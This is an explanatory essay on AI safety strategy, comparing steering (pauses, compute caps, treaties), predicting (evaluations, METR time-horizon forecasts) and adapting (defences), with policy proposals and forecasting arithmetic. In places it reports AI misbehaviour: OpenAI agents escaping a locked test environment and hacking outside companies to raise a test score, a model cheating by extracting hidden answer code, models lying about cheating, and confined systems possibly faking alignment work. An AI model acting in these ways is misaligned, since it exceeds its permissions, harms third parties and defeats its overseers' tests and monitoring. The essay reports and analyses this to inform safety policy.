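# Steering, Predicting or Adapting: Three Stances in AI Safety Strategy

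## What it means to steer, predict or adapt

AI safety strategy is the study of what governments, companies and researchers can do to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Proposals range from international treaties to laboratory tests to emergency planning. Disagreements over policy reflect a more basic disagreement about how much power people have over a technology that is still changing and how much they can know about it in advance. This disagreement divides the proposals into three stances. Steering means trying to control who builds AI systems, which ones they build and how fast. Predicting means trying to foresee AI capabilities and dangers early enough to prepare for them. Adapting means reducing the harm from existing AI capabilities through defence, response and recovery.

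Steering works only if a government or a company can act on something that changes what developers build, and that developers cannot get around for as long as the need lasts. Predicting works only if the forecast is right and comes early enough to act on. A correct warning two years ahead is useful for a safeguard that takes one year to build, but nearly useless for one that takes four. Adapting works only if the response is faster than the damage and the damage leaves somebody able to respond.

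Suppose the worry is that a chatbot could talk an amateur through making a biological weapon. People who want to steer would try to stop anyone from building or releasing a model with that skill. People who want to predict would try to work out when such a model will arrive, and would test each new model for signs of the skill. People who want to adapt would assume that the skill will exist and spread, so they would want companies that sell custom DNA to check what their customers are buying, and hospitals and health agencies to prepare for an outbreak. These approaches are compatible, and most people combine them.

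A few terms come up in all such discussions. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. The price of a given ability falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a claim by the company Mosaic two years later that it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Evaluations range from inexpensive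 sets of biology questions to expensive laboratory trials in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task.

### Older forms of the problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this seldom happens. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law-review article, attributes the lag to the fact that effects emerge only as people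 turn a technology into products, deploy them at scale and build social and economic life around them. People who hope to steer a technology by forecasting its effects therefore get reliable forecasts at about the time they lose the ability to change it.

Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes are cheap to find and undo, rather than try harder to forecast. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his proposed response. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody could know that cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if they turn out badly. He also wanted to keep several technical options alive at once, and to have many small units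 rather than a few huge ones. His cautionary cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, whose large capital requirements and long lead times made errors very costly to reverse.

Collingridge also described how a forecast can mislead by coming true. Energy planners, fearing a shortage, assume generous growth in demand and build supply to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast looks sound. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". It shows why predicting and steering are hard to keep strictly apart, since a forecast that people act on becomes one of the causes of what happens.

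Some of his advice has a close counterpart in the AI debate. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues especially for having the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence of danger turns up, which he calls "building the brakes". This is a form of steering that postpones the forecast, since people make control possible now and decide later whether to use it.

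In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, a chapter of his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky divided safety policy into two kinds. He defined anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear and learn from them how to bounce back. Banning the sale of a drug is an example of anticipation, while a biomedical industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is an example of resilience.

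Wildavsky thought resilience was the better strategy in most cases. He preferred anticipation only where people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay on Wildavsky's book and several others, the sociologist James Short (1990) explains that the choice depends on how predictable the change is and how much people know about what to do. Anticipation is the better choice when both are high. When either is low, Wildavsky recommended more resilience and less anticipation, because preventive measures taken in ignorance may do more harm than good and deprive society of the benefits of whatever they block. He based this on what he called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks. A system that shields every part from danger loses the ability to deal with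 new dangers.

Short found much of this persuasive but thought the general conclusion unsafe. He pointed out that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists discovered through careful monitoring, and that some of this monitoring might never have existed if governments had tried to anticipate hazards as little as Wildavsky wanted. Wildavsky's argument also concerns total benefits and harms, and barely addresses the people harmed by other people's errors. Backup systems divide risk only if they fail independently of the systems they back up, and in large, tightly connected systems they often do not.

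Another limit on resilience appears in Wildavsky's earlier work. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and end in catastrophe. They wrote that a society in that position would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from, and could keep reacting to the others. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which dangers, if any, fit that description.

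Wildavsky's anticipation joins two activities, foreseeing a danger and preventing it. Wiltbank, Dew and colleagues (2006), in *What to do next?*, give the reason for taking them apart. Their subject is business strategy, where the standard advice to firms facing uncertainty was either to plan or to adapt. Both schools, in their account, argued about the value of prediction because both presumed that what people can predict they can control. Wiltbank and colleagues treat prediction and control as independent, which yields a grid of four positions:

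- Planning puts much weight on prediction and little on control. The firm studies its market and positions itself for what is coming.
- Adapting puts little weight on either. The firm moves quickly as events unfold.
- The visionary position puts weight on both. The firm forms a picture of the future and pushes it through.
- The transformative position seeks control with little prediction. The firm starts from the means and partners it already has and makes something new with them.

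The last of these matters most for AI strategy because it shows that steering does not require a good forecast. A government could limit the compute used to train AI models without a firm view of when dangerous abilities will arrive. Forecasters are also sometimes right without having any influence over what happens.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, study methods for planning under deep uncertainty, where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today will serve long-term interests, instead of trying to predict the long-term future. Analysts use computers to examine a vast range of plausible futures and look for near-term strategies that do acceptably well across them, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. These strategies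 often include rules for revising them. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy that cuts emissions, with a safety valve that keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive. "Adaptive" here describes a policy that changes with circumstances, which may well be an attempt to steer. This meaning is different from adapting in the sense of defence and recovery.

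None of these works introduced the scheme of steering, predicting and adapting as applied to AI. Wiltbank and colleagues come closest, but they wrote about firms. The scheme is better treated as a composite than credited to any one author.

### Sorting the proposals

Bernardi and colleagues classify AI proposals by where they act on a five-step path to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event has wider effects. Measures that act on the first two steps modify capabilities, while those that act on the last three are adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected damage while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread.

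Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which hinders this use of the model. It can train staff to spot such emails and limit who may open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft is worth less. None of these measures changes the model itself. Bernardi and colleagues compare the division to climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares society for the warming that still occurs.

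Steering applies at the start of this chain, and adapting applies to the rest. Predicting has no step of its own, since a forecast reduces harm only by changing what somebody does at one of the five steps. The entries for predicting in the table below therefore depend heavily on how other people use the forecasts.

| Proposal | Stance | What must be true | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
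| Pause: developers stop work on more capable models for a time | Steering | Every developer near the frontier stops, and others can check | Those who stop lose ground to those who carry on |
| Compute cap: a limit on the compute that may go into a kind of AI work | Steering | Regulators can measure compute, and better algorithms do not soon make up for the shortage | Capabilities keep growing beneath the cap |
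| Waiting period: a minimum time before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones | Steering | New models speed up AI research a good deal, and outsiders can see how a company uses them | Progress hardly slows, or staff use the model anyway |
| Chip export controls | Steering | Few suppliers make the best chips, and buyers cannot smuggle, rent or replace them | The targeted country gets its compute by another route |
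| Timeline forecasts | Predicting | Forecasters are roughly right, and decision-makers act on the forecast in time | Safeguards arrive late, or money goes to distant dangers |
| Capability evaluations | Predicting; can trigger steering | Testers bring out the best a model can do, on tasks that resemble the real danger | A dangerous model passes, or a harmless one waits |
| If-then commitments: promises of set safeguards, or a halt, at a stated capability | Predicting and steering | The threshold describes the right danger, tests catch it in time, and the developer keeps its word | The developer passes the threshold unawares, or moves it |
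| Screening of DNA orders | Adapting | Nearly all suppliers screen, and an attacker has to buy from them | The attacker finds a supplier that does not screen |
| AI-assisted cyber defence | Adapting | Defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them | Attackers work through the unrepaired flaws |
| Incident reporting | Adapting; feeds predicting | Small harms come before large ones and resemble them, and companies report them | The first informative incident is a disaster |
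| Backup systems and repair plans for power, water and the like | Adapting | The backups do not fail along with the main system | One attack disables both |

### Where the classes run together

Several rows of the table carry two labels, and others could. Capability evaluations are the clearest example, because the same test can inform a forecast or lead a company to halt a project. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, explains in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that most evaluations then in use tested models on easier tasks than the ones people fear. A model that does badly on biology questions, for example, would probably be a poor adviser to someone building a weapon. A low score is therefore a short-range forecast that the danger is still some way off. A high score doesn't support that forecast, and under some company policies it can stop work.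 Under Google DeepMind's framework at the time, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold or take additional precautions.

Similarly, an if-then commitment is written in advance, when its drafters must guess which capability will matter, and takes effect later, when a test result comes in. The drafters do not have to agree on when the capability will arrive. Karnofsky counts this as a strength, since people who expect it soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can sign the same commitment. Planning still requires forecasts, though, because a company that expects to reach the threshold in a given number of years has to hire and build for it beforehand.

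DNA screening counts as adapting because it leaves AI models alone, but its purpose is to stop an attack before anyone falls ill, which is anticipation by Wildavsky's definitions. AI writers therefore use "adapting" more broadly than he uses "resilience". Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation can be reactive, responding to harm as it appears, or proactive, preparing for risks not yet realised. Proactive adaptation requires someone to foresee roughly the right danger, but not exactly when it will arrive. A screening system is useful whether the dangerous model arrives next year or in ten years, provided the system is running by then.

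Nonproliferation, which means restricting access to models, chips or knowledge so that dangerous capabilities do not spread, is another borderline case. Restricting chips affects who can build advanced AI, so it is steering by any definition. Releasing a finished model in stages, or only through a service that its developer can monitor, affects who can use the model but not who can build one. Bernardi and colleagues group such release decisions with measures that modify capabilities. It is reasonable to count these decisions as steering in a loose sense, since they too take effect before the capability reaches the public.

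Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, divides the field differently, into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development carries. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. Risk evaluation corresponds closely to predicting, and capability restraint to steering. He adds that frontier AI relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives restraint a practical target, but that research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor or prevent.

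The remaining parts of the two schemes do not match. Safety progress means making the AI systems themselves safe, while adapting concerns everything around them, including the hospitals, networks and laws that would have to absorb a failure. Carlsmith's list has no separate factor for society's defences. That is understandable, since he is concerned above all with AI that kills or disempowers humanity, and recovery plans are of little use after that. The threefold scheme, in turn, has no separate place for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This research is neither a forecast nor a defence, and it fits under steering only in the broad sense that it affects which systems developers build. Carlsmith's essay relates it to steering more exactly, treating restraint as a way to provide the time that safety progress needs, even if AI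 systems come to do most of the research.

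## The case for steering: limiting how fast AI advances

The case for slowing AI development rests on three claims: some of the harm that advanced AI could do is permanent, making the systems safe takes longer than competing developers will wait, and a developer that slows down alone mostly just gives up its place to a rival. Nearly everyone who wants to steer accepts some version of all three. They disagree about how much time safety work needs, which explains much of why some propose a ban lasting decades and others a delay of a few weeks.

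Carlsmith thinks that discussions of restraint often lose sight of how simple the basic argument is. If people at some stage have too little time to make sure that their next AI systems won't destroy humanity, humanity will be destroyed. Opponents can deny that this could realistically happen, but if they grant that it could and still reject restraint, Carlsmith writes, their plan for that situation is to die. This argument answers people who rule out restraint altogether. It does not show how likely the situation is, or that any achievable restraint would help, and Carlsmith agrees that the hard questions are about what is feasible and desirable in practice.

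The idea of slowing AI development drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. No pause followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so looking for dangerous tendencies in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and he now wants to slow down. But the models most worth studying are also closer to being dangerous, so waiting for them before slowing down is risky.

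### Plan S: a treaty against superintelligence

The strictest of the detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues expect that learning how could take decades. In the wider debate, this approach is called Plan S.

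Scher and colleagues make the strongest form of the claim about permanent harm. They think humanity would probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes that AI could cause, such as engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and wars. But they think it would not recover from AI systems able to disempower it for good. Even Wildavsky and Weiner wanted anticipation for this kind of danger. Scher and colleagues expect trouble because a model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that sets as many as trillions of numbers, not from developers writing it line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust the numbers by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have also failed at easier versions of the problem, since users can still trick models into forbidden answers and some models cheat on their tasks and lie about it.

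Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that many experts put the chance at about that level. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would turn out extremely badly. These estimates are opinions about an event with no precedent, and are much less reliable than the failure rate of a reactor part. But the argument could still hold if the estimates were much too high, because regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict rules against risks that, according to Scher and colleagues, are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

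The treaty's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would be monitored, and below 10²² they could train without either. The ceiling is low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025 that took about four times as many operations. People could go on using existing models, and the draft allows for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

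Coalition governments would check compliance by locating the world's AI chips through supply records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to tell whether the owners were training new models or only running existing ones. The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against states that cheated or refused to join, and could then disrupt their projects by other means.

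The treaty would also ban some research. Its drafters call such bans "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, historically by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and anyone could then train a model with that ability without telling the authorities. A single invention can also match years of ordinary progress, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it reduced the computation needed by about as much as two years of such progress.

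The treaty's limits on algorithmic research are also the hardest to enforce. Carlsmith points out that each improvement in algorithms makes any hardware that inspectors have missed more powerful, and the research is hard to monitor. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. That is a reasonable answer as long as people do the research. But they also warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is more invasive. In November 2025 they thought their draft was technically sufficient. Ten months later, Amodei attributed a sharp acceleration in progress mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A government adopting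 the treaty today would probably need the more invasive controls.

Critics of such a regime fear what governments would do with the power to track chips and question scientists. Scher and colleagues concede the danger and suggest narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency. Their main answer is that having no treaty would be more dangerous, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, which could leave between one and ten people in control of it. This will persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, but those who think it is remote will see little reason to accept new surveillance powers.

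Their answer to people who would rather build defences, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend, also depends partly on what superintelligence would make possible. They find it overwhelmingly likely that some new technology would be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, but nobody can check this claim because the technology does not exist yet. They also argue, more modestly and without assuming superintelligence, that even where defenders win in the end, attackers may have AI that can break into critical systems before anyone has secured them all.

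A much shorter halt might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues say this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. It would also be hard to know whether the systems doing the research were trying to help, or whether people could get useful work out of them if they were not.

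### Plan A: a slower approach under guard

Plan A, the subject of the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, takes that gamble with heavy safeguards. In the forecasting group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the race between companies ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040, about a year before the race would have produced it. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The group accepts the three claims and fears a successful race almost as much as a failed one, because success would give a tiny number of people control of the world's only superintelligent systems for some months.

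The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments do not trust each other, so the deal has to hold even if each cheats as hard as it can. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then trace the existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide, and the group estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent. All these chips go to sites that the other side's auditors can inspect, with monitoring technology that would take a year or two to develop. The governments set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together.

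In the mid-2030s they keep AI capped at about the level of the most gifted humans. Systems at that level might be untrustworthy, so the plan relies mainly on confinement. The data centres have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor for suspicious behaviour. The confined systems then work on alignment. This partly answers Scher and colleagues. Confinement and monitoring can prevent an escape, but they cannot guarantee honest research, and Alexander says much of the early effort would go into getting the systems to do good alignment work rather than fake it.

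Plan A also differs from Plan S over the danger of going too slowly. Alexander worries that agreements between rivals do not last. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, but the last expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He also worries that a government could train a military AI on the 1.5 per cent of chips that the search missed, though the group calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also improve, until anybody with university-grade hardware could build something dangerous. And a long delay leaves humanity exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that safe AI might reduce. Together, these risks suggest a delay of a decade or two.

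Scher and colleagues prefer a treaty that permits a long halt, which leaders could later shorten. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially. Whether a longer halt would be safer depends a good deal on the hidden chips. These chips become more dangerous when their owners have the best algorithms, and Plan A calls for publishing those algorithms. The decade that the AI Futures Project calculates has to allow for that disadvantage, and if the true figure is three or four years, the plan's timetable fails.

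Open research solves a problem Carlsmith raises. An agreement that only halts progress, which he calls "red-lighting", is fairly easy to design. An agreement that also allows new models once they are safe enough, or "green-lighting", needs international inspectors who can judge the models. He doubts that inspectors could do so unless countries shared algorithms and other secrets. Under Plan A, few such secrets would remain.

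The scenario is least convincing on politics. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post points out that American leaders would have to adopt the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028, and asks why a government that had done so would leave such a weapon in private hands instead of taking over the companies. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that anyone will carry it out. Alexander acknowledges that the authors simply assume America acts wisely, while requiring every other country to behave believably. They think China would plausibly agree because it shares the fears and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A scenario can show that a plan's parts fit together, but it gives little reason to expect that the United States would adopt the plan in the first place.

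### What the companies' employees asked for

Employees of frontier AI companies made a much milder request on 28 July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures by its own count. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a slightly higher figure the next day. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request closely resembles Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes first.

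The signatories fully accept that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They are more cautious about the need for more time. They see a real risk that automated research will push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and they want the option to slow down if it does. The joint text does not mention extinction, though some of the personal comments come close. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" that humanity must coordinate to survive. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the ability to slow down, but much weaker evidence of how many would use it today.

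OpenAI endorsed the effort in similar terms. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a statement in which the company says it expects that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident forced the company to pause its own training. He also said that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden around" new capabilities, so on this view steering also helps with adapting.

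In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped. Whether AI companies are in one is disputed. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the view that a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. If no global pause comes, he thinks the best remaining chance is for safety-minded companies to keep a lead over the others, then pause at the last moment for as many months as they are ahead and put their most advanced models to work on alignment. A company that dropped out earlier could not do this because it would have no lead.

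Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a pause can be both unilateral and conditional. A company would announce that it had stopped capability research, on terms that suit its organisation, and move the staff to alignment and products. If nobody followed, it would start again. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to stop if others do, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions. His version limits the drawbacks of a pause to the length of the trial, which answers much of Alexander's objection. Its benefit depends on whether rivals would follow. OpenAI's pause is a poor test of that because OpenAI was responding to its own failure.

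### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's September essay goes further than the letter he signed, because he wants companies to slow down now. The acceleration in AI research and the Hugging Face incident convinced him, though the incident hurt no one and did little damage. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

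His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

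Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation along these lines, including a waiting period for much stronger models. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. So he agrees that competition leaves too little time for safety, but thinks the shortage is small enough to make up without a halt.

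The AI Futures Project replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) welcomes most of the proposed law but rejects the estimate behind it. The group thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long enough slowdown requires an international deal. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate for Plan A or Plan S. It would turn to Plan B only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Plan B is to resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while using other means to slow China down.

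Mowshowitz (2026) attacks the same assumption in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Amodei asserts, but does not argue, that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. The dispute is over whether this will remain true of systems more capable than the people checking them. Nobody has yet aligned such a system, so neither side has direct evidence, and "a year or two" and "many years" are both judgements. If Lifland is wrong, the world waits longer than necessary for medicines and wealth, and may run some risk from rivals who did not wait, whereas if Amodei is wrong, the mistake could be impossible to correct.

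A pause within one country appears feasible, contrary to Amodei's view. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government could impose one with almost no preparation, for instance by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. They would treat this as a stopgap until better rules were ready. They also dispute that an American slowdown would simply help China. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones and can steal American algorithms, so weaker American models would leave them with less to copy. This reduces the disadvantage of pausing first but does not remove it, because Chinese researchers also make their own progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

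### Starting again from a worse position

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) objects to a pause because he thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume it "in a worse position later on." He prefers pacing because governments would choose a speed, going faster when defences are in good shape and slower when institutions cannot keep up.

The objection is strongest against a pause with no plan for ending it. The AI Futures Project has a plan, with negotiations during the pause and Plan B if they fail, and Scher and colleagues would lift their ban only after alignment researchers had built up years of demonstrated success. A treaty that collapsed early would still fit Leicht's description, as would a pause during which hardware and algorithms kept improving. Carlsmith warns that this could create an "overhang", in which the accumulated progress reaches society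 all at once, before people have had a chance to adapt. Plan A's rising ceiling would lessen this danger, and so would any form of pacing that lets people get used to each level of capability before the next. But a slowdown that binds only some developers also makes them fall behind the others, so pacing reduces the problem Leicht describes but doesn't eliminate it.

Carlsmith's greatest worries about restraint are political. International schemes tend to concentrate both power and AI development, especially if they must approve new models as well as stop them. They may also unwisely cede ground to authoritarian governments, and a clumsy attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Plan A addresses concentration with public research and many competing companies, and its mutual inspections are meant to avoid ceding ground to authoritarian governments. None of the proposals guarantees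 competent execution. Carlsmith still wants to build the capacity to slow AI development. He notes that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before when they had the political will, which might change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

Leicht thinks Congress and the White House could soon be willing to constrain AI, with or without a deal with China, because the American lead is large enough to allow it and the speed of progress will start to frighten people. If no workable method is ready by then, he expects politicians to choose a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning new models. He thinks even people who want AI to advance quickly have reason to support pacing, because a crackdown is most likely if AI advances faster than institutions can handle.

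## The case for predicting: forecasting and preparing

Leicht fears that politicians will want to act on AI and find no workable method ready. This is a problem of lead time, and it applies to more than pacing. Plan A's chip monitoring would take a year or two to develop. Laws have to be drafted and passed, and a research programme needs staff before it can produce anything. If a defence takes two years to build and a government waits for proof of the danger, the defence will arrive at least two years after the danger does. A government that starts work based on a forecast can be wrong about the date by many months and still do better than one that waits.

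Predicting also requires less of other people than steering does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish policies that restrict freedom, such as licences for building certain models, from those that do not, such as funding for defences. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Most forecasts about advanced AI are beliefs of that kind. A forecast too uncertain to justify a ban may still justify some spending, because if it is wrong, the loss is mostly money.

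*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares this to military planning. (Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and the researchers directed and checked their work.) Defence planners argue about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one without waiting to agree. They look for contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for at short notice. Forecasters have four main ways of finding such contingencies in AI.

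### Extrapolating a trend

Extrapolation needs a quantity that somebody has measured in roughly the same way for years. For AI, the best-known is the time horizon, measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

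The forecaster plots the horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale that gives every doubling the same height. If the points lie near a straight line, the forecaster extends it. The time to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(target ÷ start).

Suppose the horizon is 8 hours, a working day, and a planner wants to know when it will reach 167 hours, a working month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses the same two milestones. The horizon would have to grow about 21-fold, which is about 4.4 doublings. That would take about 17.5 months if it doubles every 4 months, or about 31 months if it doubles every 7.

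The arithmetic is easy, but every input is an assumption:

- The starting value depends on scoring. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success.
- The doubling time depends on the period. METR (2026) found a doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days, a little over 4 months, among models released since 2023.
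- The method treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.
- The planner also has to assume that the test tasks resemble the work that matters. METR's are self-contained and a computer can mark most of them, which is untrue of most jobs.

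The doubling time seems more certain than the starting value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would move the planner's date by about 5 months at the faster pace and 8 months at the slower one.

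Suppose the planner runs a two-year programme to replace insecure software in hospitals and waterworks, fearing that an AI able to do a month of expert work could break into systems that are now too laborious to attack. That AI arrives more than six months before the programme ends at the faster pace, and almost seven months after it ends at the slower pace. A planner who cannot tell which pace will hold should replace the most exposed systems in the first 17 months and the rest later.

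Measuring again partway through would be of limited help. After seven months, the horizon would be 27 hours on the faster trend and 16 on the slower one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for one model early this year, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. A measurement that imprecise could not distinguish the two trends, though METR has since added longer tasks.

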